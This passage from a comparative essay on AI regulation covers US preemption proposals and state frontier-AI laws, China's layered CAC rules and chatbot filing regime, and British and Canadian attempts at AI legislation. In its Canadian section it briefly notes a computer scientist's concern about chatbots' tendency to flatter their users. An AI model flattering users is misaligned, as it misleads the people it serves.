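Congress was meanwhile considering proposals that would give something in return for preempting state laws. In March 2026, the Executive Office of the President called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in its *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them.

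Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal proposal that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use the models. The draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, part of another California law on watermarking, and the safety rules for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules.

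Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, objected that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, and a ceiling forbids them. Suppose a federal law gave developers fifteen days to report a serious incident, while New York gave them three. New York's deadline would remain valid under a floor but not under a ceiling.

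The sponsors narrowed their proposal in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the new FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. Its requirements depend on a developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses and individuals that use AI, protections for minors or states' own purchasing. On 19 November Trahan went further, calling for "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand.

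By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, so the states remained free to legislate. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but treats a federal standard as possible. A bill to create one would still have to get past the filibuster and Trump's veto.

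### Three states that settled for less

California, New York and Colorado each considered a strict AI law and ended up with a weaker one. The California and New York laws focus mainly on companies that develop the most capable models. Colorado's 2024 Act was the closest any state came to a general AI statute, because it covered important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care.

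| State | Stricter version | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2024 bill with safety duties backed by legal liability, vetoed by the governor | 2025 law requiring published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | 2025 bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation | Law signed in December 2025 with first fines of up to $1 million and incident reports within 72 hours |
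| Colorado | 2024 Act requiring reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with impact assessments | 2026 law based mainly on notices to the people affected |

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the 2024 Act with open reservations. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it on 14 May, before it took effect. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The EU also postponed its high-risk rules before they took effect, but kept most of their content.

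ABC News reports that state legislators are returning with narrower bills, for instance on chatbots that talk to children. States also borrow from one another. New York's governor brought her state's bill closer to California's before signing it. In 2026 the Illinois legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that took elements from both and added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own safety policies.

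### Party and AI in the state legislatures

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, counted 181 AI bills in the states between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law. They collected more than 1,700 votes from 32 roll calls. At first the parties divided less over AI than over other subjects, but by the final year the average AI vote split them more than the average vote on all subjects. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers, while support for bills meant to promote the AI industry showed no clear pattern by party or ideology.

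The study also found that states where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to adopt an AI law, though this result is statistically weak. Higher unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer laws. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators did not want to seem indifferent to jobs and prices, but other explanations are possible. Unemployment rose sharply in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. The inflation figure is national, so it varies only from year to year, and its link to fewer laws could be due to anything else that changed over the same years.

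Three of the results bear on institutional theory. States that had already adopted an AI law had about eight times the odds of proposing another bill, allowing for the other factors in the model. Path dependence would predict this, but an enthusiastic legislature would also pass a first law and propose more. A neighbouring state's AI law made no measurable difference, which counts against simple imitation in those years, although New York and Illinois later borrowed openly from California. The model omits a variable for whether one party held both chambers, because it predicted adoption perfectly. Presumably no legislature with divided control had passed an AI law. Veto-point theory would predict that, but few states have divided legislatures.

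Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied why the parties began to divide over AI. In late 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for about 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties disagreed more about methods. While 67% of Democrats chose formal government regulation, only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred lighter oversight or self-regulation. Republicans also thought it much more important to listen to private companies than Democrats did. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted responded, so those already interested in AI may be overrepresented.

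Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with four case studies of laws that passed. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican sponsor wanted courts to use only risk-scoring tools shown to be free of bias. After opponents disputed that bias was a problem, he dropped that requirement and kept the one for public access to the tools' data and documents. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers should tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against a bill requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity.

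The other two cases come from Colorado. In 2021 a bill against discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with ten insurance associations opposed and twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups in favour. The next year a stricter bill on facial recognition won more Republican support. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses testified against it. The researchers argue that legislators and advocates can often choose which existing policy area to attach AI to, and that they keep bipartisan support by avoiding areas where the parties already have fixed positions.

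Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they cannot say whether the same tactics often fail. Still, their account helps explain later events. The 2026 Illinois bill, which passed almost unanimously, concerned catastrophes and audits, issues not yet associated with either party. Colorado's 2024 Act concerned discrimination, on which the parties were already opposed, and was replaced in less than two years. But polarisation cannot have been the only cause, because a Democratic governor in a state with a Democratic legislature signed the weaker replacement.

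### What lobbying explains

Company lobbying explains that retreat, and what the state laws contain, better than the number of veto points does. In all three states Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship, so Republicans could not have blocked the stricter versions. Technology companies objected to those versions, and governors feared driving away investment. According to ABC News, governors vetoed or derailed earlier bills because they thought them too onerous for the industry's development.

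Lobbying explains federal policy less well. If companies usually got what they wanted from Congress, strict AI rules would fail and preemption of state laws would pass, but both have failed. Many of the largest AI companies and investors supported preemption, as did the president, yet Congress did not pass a statute in two years. An explanation based on veto points predicts both failures, because veto points obstruct any change, whether it would help companies or burden them.

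But the companies disagreed. Anthropic opposed the 2025 ban and supported California's law. Campaigners also lobbied against preemption, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to reject it. A divided industry facing organised opponents might have lost even in a legislature with few veto points. The 99–1 vote is also weak evidence that veto points mattered, since the filibuster did not apply and almost nobody voted to keep the ban. Institutions still mattered in that vote, because federalism had given governors and attorneys general their own laws and powers to defend.

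### How path-dependent is the American regime?

On the first of the four checks, members of Congress did propose alternatives. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, suggested a federal agency to license advanced models, but their plan never came close to the 60 Senate votes it would have needed. The ban on state laws came closer to becoming law, since the House passed it and it needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Under that ban, the United States could have had neither a federal AI statute nor enforceable state ones.

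Each new state law creates feedback by giving some officials a reason to resist preemption. In 2022, for example, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected to the federal privacy bill partly because it would have overridden her state's stronger law. Companies' spending on compliance probably has less effect. The June draft's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk closely match California's, so a developer that complies with California's law could reuse much of that work under a federal one. This makes it easier to move away from separate state laws, whereas the kind of feedback Pierson describes would make it harder.

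Some parts of the US regime have been much easier to reverse than others. Trump ended Biden's order with a signature, and neither the agencies nor the companies had adapted to it enough to prevent him, which is strong evidence against path dependence in executive policy. Colorado also replaced its Act easily. Preempting state laws has proved hard, but it might have been just as hard before any state had an AI law, because the filibuster and the committees already existed. Path dependence in Levi's sense requires such obstacles to grow, and the preemption proposals suggest that they have grown somewhat. The proposals narrowed from a ten-year ban on most state AI laws in 2025 to a three-year ban on state laws about model development in June 2026, and then to three areas of regulation in July. In November, Trahan proposed protecting stricter state laws altogether. The growing number of state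 laws is one likely reason for this change, but Trahan made her last proposal just after Democrats had won control of Congress.

The change of president explains the end of Biden's order better than institutions do, but it does not explain the return of safety reviews in June 2026, when Trump changed his own policy. What the new Congress does may help show whether institutions or lobbying better explains the survival of state laws. If it passes minimum standards that states can exceed, it will layer federal rules on top of state laws that their defenders were strong enough to keep. If it instead passes a law that most large developers support and that bars states from setting stricter rules, state laws will have been easier to displace than the failed attempts of 2025 and 2026 suggested, and lobbying will look like the better explanation.

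## China: AI rules that grew out of internet regulation

China, like the United States, has no general AI statute, but its national government has issued binding AI rules since 2021. Each set of rules covers one kind of service, such as recommendation feeds or chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote most of them and reused many of the requirements it already imposed on websites and social media.

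### An internet regulator takes up AI

The State Council, China's cabinet, set up the predecessor of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in 2011 to coordinate the control of online content. In 2014 the State Council gave the agency authority over content nationwide, and the Communist Party made it the office of a new group on internet policy led by Xi Jinping. The CAC is therefore a party body as well as a state regulator. In 2018 the CAC and the police ministry began to require a security assessment from online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities", which covers most services that people can use to spread opinions or organise. A 2019 rule on online audio and video made providers label material produced with AI.

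The Ministry of Science and Technology was responsible for AI policy as a whole and coordinated the State Council's 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The CAC became involved because of news feeds. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the official term "algorithmic recommendation" to a 2017 party backlash against ByteDance, whose apps let software choose each reader's stories. The party saw this as a threat to its control of the news agenda. Face-swap videos then drew regulators' attention to deepfakes, according to a later paper by Sheehan. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for measures on both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Both concerned online content, so the CAC was the obvious agency to write the rules.

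This was conversion, since the party turned an existing agency to a new purpose. The rules that followed are a clear case of layering.

### What each rule took from earlier ones

| Rules, with start date | Main additions | Taken over from earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Algorithm registry, right to turn recommendations off | Security assessment, content duties |
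| Synthetic media, January 2023 | Wider labelling, prompts to obtain consent | Registry, security assessment, content duties |
| Generative AI services, August 2023 | Duties on training data | Registry, security assessment, labels, content duties |
| Labelling, September 2025 | Hidden labels in a file's metadata | Visible labels |
| Human-like AI, 2026 | Safeguards against emotional dependence | Registry, security assessment, content duties |

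The rule on recommendation algorithms required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to manually adjust their lists of hot topics to match government priorities. It also created the registry, an online database in which companies describe how they trained an algorithm and on what data. The registry covers algorithms with "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase the CAC had already used in 2018.

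The CAC and two ministries completed the synthetic-media rule on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On paper the rule already covered most generative AI, but regulators had written it with deepfakes in mind, and labelling a chatbot's output does little about false or forbidden answers. Within five months, the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI. Sheehan calls this approach iterative, because when officials find a rule inadequate, they issue another to fill the gaps. Companies then have to work out how the rules fit together, a burden Chinese regulators consider acceptable.

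The 2025 labelling rules require visible or embedded labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes much of the stricter enforcement in 2026 to these rules. In a campaign against AI misuse that year, officials removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules on human-like chatbots that would require providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

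### Registering a chatbot

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer the public a chatbot. The generative AI rules would not apply if only its own staff used the chatbot, but because it is for the public, the company first tests it against a technical standard. Under the 2024 version, issued by a standards committee linked to the CAC, companies had to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. They also needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The chatbot had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. But it could refuse no more than 5% of another set, which included ordinary questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass simply by making its chatbot avoid politics.

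The start-up sends its assessment to the CAC's office in Zhejiang province, which runs its own tests and passes the file to Beijing. This is officially only a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence because the company cannot launch until the CAC accepts it. The company must also enter its algorithm in the registry created for recommendation feeds, and the CAC publishes a shortened version of the entry. Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five entries for a single app because each entry covers one algorithm. After launch, the company must label the chatbot's output and keep it within the content rules. If the company later gives the chatbot the personality of a friend or partner, the rules on human-like AI apply too.

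The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), which Sheehan wrote with Scott Singer. They take the increase as a sign that officials had become confident of controlling the models' output. Part of the increase must be due to timing, since the rules only took effect in August 2023 and many companies did not yet have a model to file.

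### Who shapes the rules

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as passing through a funnel with four layers. An event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem, and Xi's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue over solutions, and the ministries turn some of those solutions into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

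Academics and journalists had documented how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous schedules, so the final recommendation rule protects workers whose hours an algorithm sets. Officials added limits on price discrimination to the rule during the 2021 campaign against large technology companies. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, popularised "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted the term in its next rule.

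Xi sets the general direction, but Sheehan found no sign that he had managed the details of AI rules as he did with the Zero COVID lockdowns. The CAC usually wrote the draft, often with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries, and then brought those ministries in as co-signatories. This won their support and gave the CAC more help with enforcement. The process can also be slow and confusing. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* notes that supervision by several departments can raise coordination costs and the burden on companies.

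Local governments have some freedom as well. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes a system that looks centralised but relies on local experimentation and competition between regions. In the 2026 campaign, for example, Beijing's authorities told platforms to improve their content-review systems, while Shanghai's pushed them to audit themselves.

### Strict and lenient periods

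The draft rule on generative AI, published in April 2023, would have required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. No company that trains a model on billions of web pages could do this. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, and Baidu, which had just released its Ernie Bot to invited users, lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, required providers only to take effective measures to improve their data, exempted models not offered to the public, and dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months of an unlawful answer. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, signed it second, after the CAC, and the order of signatures roughly indicates influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

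Singer and Sheehan argue that this episode is part of a cycle in which the party tightens control when it is confident about China's technology and economy, and loosens it when it feels weak. From 2017 to early 2020 the party encouraged AI and regulated little. It then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022. During the crackdown, Chinese firms dominated facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. The party loosened control after ChatGPT showed that China was behind and after American export controls threatened the country's supply of chips. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023.

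In *High Wire* (2024), a book on the regulation of Chinese technology companies, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang attributes similar swings to the structure of the Chinese state. She argues that power is so concentrated at the top that agencies wait for a signal from the leadership. While the leaders favour growth, officials hold back and problems accumulate. When the leaders become alarmed, agencies compete to show their zeal and go too far. This scares investors and hurts the economy, so the leaders order a retreat. The crackdown fits this account well. Regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in April 2021, and began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi that July.

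Zhang's theory is institutional, but it predicts volatility, whereas path dependence predicts that a country will continue its existing approach. They can both be right, since officials may alternate between strict and lenient enforcement while the registry and the security assessment stay in place.

The return to strictness after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 is less certain. Singer and Sheehan suggest that R1's success restored the party's confidence, and they cite the labelling rules of March 2025 as an early sign of tightening. But the CAC had published a draft of those rules in September 2024, four months before R1. Singer and Sheehan are also cautious about their prediction, because the economy was still weak in 2025, which favoured looser rules, while the party's renewed confidence favoured stricter ones.

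### The AI law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft AI law for the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Sheehan expected the law to follow the pattern of internet regulation, in which ministries issued narrow rules for years before the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 drew on them. He thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had drafted their own version by August 2023, when DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) discussed it. The scholars proposed a new national AI office and a list of AI activities that would need a permit.

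The government then delayed its law, which Singer and Sheehan connect with the turn towards growth. Officials have since repeatedly promised progress. In March 2026 the chairman of the NPC's Standing Committee said it would step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The State Council's May agenda included faster work on a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The planning commission promised in July to speed up the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the commission repeated the promise on 3 November, when China still had no national AI statute. On 6 November the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities and ratified an agreement to set up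 a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but it did not pass an AI law. As of early December 2026 the government had not published an official draft.

Chinese authorities have also extended older laws to AI. The NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding an Article 20 that commits the state to supporting AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies but gives later AI rules a basis in statute. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on liability for harms such as deepfakes and voice cloning, based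 on existing laws including the Civil Code.

The planning commission's official said in November that the general law would sum up China's experience of AI governance, so it will probably build on the existing rules. But the CAC may not control it. The planning commission, whose main concern is the economy, has made the most specific promises about the law.

### Institutions and industry in Canada and China

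Institutions may also affect what kind of AI industry a country has to regulate. In *Technological trajectories as an outcome of the structure-agency interplay*, Gherhes, Yu and colleagues compared Canada and China by interviewing 58 people in Montreal and Toronto and 67 in Beijing, Shenzhen, Suzhou and other Chinese cities between April 2018 and October 2020. The interviewees included company staff, officials, academics and investors. The researchers coded the transcripts with categories drawn mainly from institutional theory and checked them against policy documents.

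Canada had long-term public funding for research, strict privacy laws and a cautious business culture. In the researchers' account, these produced excellent science and a strong interest in ethics, but few large AI companies. China had weak privacy rules, low barriers to entry and a public that welcomed new technology, so its companies concentrated on selling applications. One interviewee at a face-recognition company estimated that a typical county-level city would need more than 10,000 surveillance cameras, worth over 200 million yuan, and attributed this demand to lax regulation. Companies also helped make the rules. Another face-recognition company published its own privacy standard, which the Shenzhen police adopted in 2017.

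The study explains industrial development, not regulation, and its interviews ended more than a year before China's first binding AI rule, so "lax regulation" describes an earlier period. The two countries also differ in more than their institutions. China's vast domestic market, for instance, would favour commercial applications under almost any privacy law. The study is still useful because it shows how Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent became large enough to influence later rules.

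### Path dependence, party power and rivalry

Sheehan's account of the registry is good evidence of feedback within the regulator. Officials could refer to the registry in each new rule instead of creating a new procedure, and staff learned from using it. At early filing meetings, CAC officials reportedly knew so little about the technology that company representatives had to explain it in metaphors. By 2023 the agency could adapt the same procedure to chatbots within months. There is less evidence of feedback among companies, which have adapted to the filing system but have not campaigned to keep it.

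The CAC was the only likely choice to regulate AI for online content, because it already had the legal authority and the procedures. For AI in general, China had other options. The science ministry had led policy until 2020 and could have kept the lead, and the scholars' draft of 2023 would have put a new office in charge.

A serious objection to path dependence is that a one-party state can change course at will. In 2021 the party wiped out most of the for-profit tutoring industry, worth tens of billions of dollars, and in December 2022 it abandoned Zero COVID within weeks. A government that can make such disruptive changes could surely abolish an algorithm registry. The softening of 2023 took only three months and required no vote. Yet the CAC removed the demands that companies could not meet and kept the registry, the security assessment and the duties on content. Path dependence predicts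 this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that the party still wanted to control information and these were the tools it had. Only an attempt to abolish them could show whether reversal is hard in Levi's sense, and the leadership has not tried.

China has not passed an AI law after more than three years of announcements, which is a problem for the strongest version of the objection, that its leaders can legislate whenever they like. If they could, the delay would mean that they did not really want a law. That is possible, especially while they were worried about growth. Disagreement between the CAC, the planning commission and other ministries is at least as likely a cause, and it would mean that China has something like veto points inside its bureaucracy.

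Competition with the United States explains the timing of some changes better than their content. The first two rules grew out of worries about news feeds and deepfakes in China between 2017 and 2019, and the recommendation rule does not use the term "artificial intelligence". Sheehan concludes that Chinese officials saw global leadership in regulation as a "nice-to-have". Rivalry explains the 2023 softening much better, since ChatGPT and the chip controls had by then made China's lag obvious. But the economy was in trouble in the same months, and Baidu and others were lobbying for their own reasons, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much rivalry contributed.

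Rivalry can also justify stricter rules. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks as AI becomes a key area of global competition, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Since rivalry can justify both looser and stricter rules, an explanation based on it has to specify when to expect each. Singer and Sheehan's theory at least predicts looser rules when China's leaders think the country is behind.

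The general law should be a better test than any of these episodes. If it keeps the registry and the security assessment even with the planning commission in charge, the case for path dependence will look stronger, because an agency with different priorities will have found the CAC's system worth keeping. If a new office easily replaces them, the party's freedom to change course will be the better explanation.

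## Britain and Canada: two similar parliaments and two plans for AI law

Britain and Canada each have a government that answers to an elected House of Commons, with one member per district, and an unelected upper chamber that usually gives way to the Commons. Both also put public money into AI research early. Britain set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015, and Canada adopted a national AI strategy in 2017 with C$125 million for research. Yet the Canadian government proposed a general AI statute in 2022, while the British government decided against one in 2023. By December 2026, neither country had passed such a law.

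### Comparing most-similar cases

Political scientists call this a comparison of most-similar cases. A researcher chooses countries that are alike in many ways but had different outcomes, then looks for what else differs between them. The reasoning goes back to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" of 1843. Britain and Canada share a voting system and a basic form of parliament, so these features cannot by themselves explain why only Canada proposed a statute. At least four differences between the countries remain as possible explanations.

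| | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Government's position in the Commons | Majority, 2023–2026 | Minority, 2022–2025 |
| Division of powers | Mostly central, with some devolution | Federal |
| Relation to the EU | Left in 2020 | Never a member |
| National data-protection authority | Could fine companies | Could investigate and recommend |

With only two countries to compare, each of these four differences fits the outcome equally well, and so does every combination of them, which gives 15 possible explanations. Even if one difference alone explained the outcome, a researcher would need at least two more countries to identify it. The first would have to resemble Canada in two of the four respects and Britain in the other two, which would leave two candidates. The second would have to resemble Canada in one of those and Britain in the other. Few such countries exist, so most of the evidence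 has to come from the order of events inside each country.

The result also depends on which outcome the researcher wants to explain. Britain and Canada differ in whether the government proposed a general AI statute, but neither parliament passed one. If the researcher wants to explain why neither statute passed, the features the two countries share become possible causes again. A minority government cannot be a necessary condition for that failure, because British governments had majorities.

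### Britain's plan for its existing regulators

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper with five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The government asked existing regulators to apply these principles within their own sectors and gave them no new powers. A bank that used AI to decide on loans, for example, already answered to the Financial Conduct Authority for how it treated customers and to the Information Commissioner for how it used their data, and equality law banned it from discriminating. Under the plan, the regulators would explain how the principles applied to the bank.

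The government said it might later place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. In February 2024 it gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise and accepted that the developers of the most capable models would probably need binding rules eventually. The main gap in the plan was that no sector regulator was responsible for companies that train general-purpose models.

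Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to set binding rules for the "handful" of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and in July it won a majority of 174 seats. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the intention but did not list an AI bill. In 2025 ministers spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and delayed it until at least 2026. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking about "the promised AI Bill", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to know the risks.

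Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, disbanded the science and technology department that had written the 2023 plan. Peers questioned the decision in July, according to Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, warning that existing legislation could not manage the risks, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). The government kept its policy, and its reply of 20 November again stressed the role of existing regulators.

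Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a stranger case for relying on existing law. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, partly because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer whom Breese quotes thought this claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training.

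### AI rules inside a cyber-security bill

Britain may still get binding rules for some AI developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. Twelve regulators enforce the existing rules, each in its own sector, according to a UK Parliament statement. In February 2026 a minister persuaded an MP to withdraw amendments on AI, arguing that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and should not single out one source of risk, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records.

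Eight months later the government wanted to single out AI. In September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government was considering how the bill could cover cyber attacks by AI and loss of control over AI, for instance through reports of near misses. The government tabled an amendment a week later.

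Accounts of the amendment differ. Smith's (2026) opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, which criticises the amendment, describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. If a power company used a model, the model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the more modest aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Both could be accurate, because the government plans to settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

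The bill had still not become law on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims as human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial uses. Asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). He gave no timetable and conceded that the cyber bill did not fully address the wider problems of AI.

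### The Canadian bill that died in committee

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27. The first two parts would have replaced the federal privacy law for companies and created a tribunal to hear privacy cases.

Under AIDA, a company responsible for an AI system would have had to decide whether the system was "high-impact". If so, the company would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether its measures worked, publish a plain-language description, and tell the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause serious harm. The minister could have ordered an audit or told the company to stop using the system. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

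But the bill did not define "high-impact". The cabinet would have done that later by regulation, so members of Parliament had to debate duties without knowing who would have to follow them. Critics also objected that the enforcer, a new AI and Data Commissioner, would have been an official in Champagne's department, which was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. The bill left out most government uses of AI, and it defined harm as harm to individuals, which made it hard to cover damage to groups or elections.

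The government introduced AIDA without first holding a public consultation. Minister Champagne later cited more than 300 meetings about the bill, but most were with businesses. In autumn 2023, after several witnesses had testified to the committee on the original text, he proposed extensive amendments that addressed some of the criticism. The amendments listed seven classes of high-impact system, including systems for hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose AI.

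The committee began voting on Bill C-27 in April 2024, starting with the privacy provisions, and stalled over the proposed tribunal. The committee had not reached AIDA when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bill. Members could have revived it in a new session, but Mark Carney, Trudeau's successor, called an election before Parliament returned.

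Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in 2025 that the government would not revive AIDA in its old form and would emphasize economic benefits more. Nichols interviewed Solomon about why he wanted Canadians to adopt AI and why the country needed "sovereign" alternatives to foreign technology (*Q&A*, 2026). In June 2026 the government published a new AI strategy and introduced another privacy bill, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026).

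A separate online-safety bill, C-34, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, lower the risk of harmful content and have a protocol for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). A computer scientist quoted in Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026) wanted the bill to do more about chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. In July the government also began consulting on whether people should be told when they are dealing with AI (The Canadian Press, *Human or AI bot?*, 2026). These measures are much narrower than AIDA and keep AI and privacy in different bills, so a dispute over one need not delay the other.

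### Votes in the Commons

A British government with a majority faces few veto points. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them, and by convention it does not block a manifesto promise. Labour had the votes to pass its AI bill from July 2024. The theory predicts only that such a government can legislate, so it is consistent with Labour's failure to do so but cannot explain it.

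Canada's experience also doesn't fit a simple version of the theory well. Trudeau's Liberals proposed the broader law even though they lacked a majority. The opposition parties could outvote them in committee, which helps explain why the dispute over the tribunal held up the whole bill. From late September 2024, a Conservative protest over government documents also blocked nearly all other business in the Commons.

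But the same minority Parliament had passed two other disputed digital laws, the Online Streaming Act and the Online News Act, each in under fifteen months. Bill C-27, which contained AIDA, had been before it for more than thirty months. The Liberals had found partners for the other two laws, so minority government alone does not explain why AIDA failed. Weak drafting, late amendments and the decision to attach it to a contested privacy reform also delayed it, and it had still not passed when the session ended.

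The Lords may have influenced British ministers without having a veto. In 2025 peers repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government won, but only after a long and embarrassing dispute. An AI bill would have given the same peers another opportunity to add such amendments, a plausible reason for ministers to wait until they had a copyright policy.

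### Privacy law, Brexit and Washington

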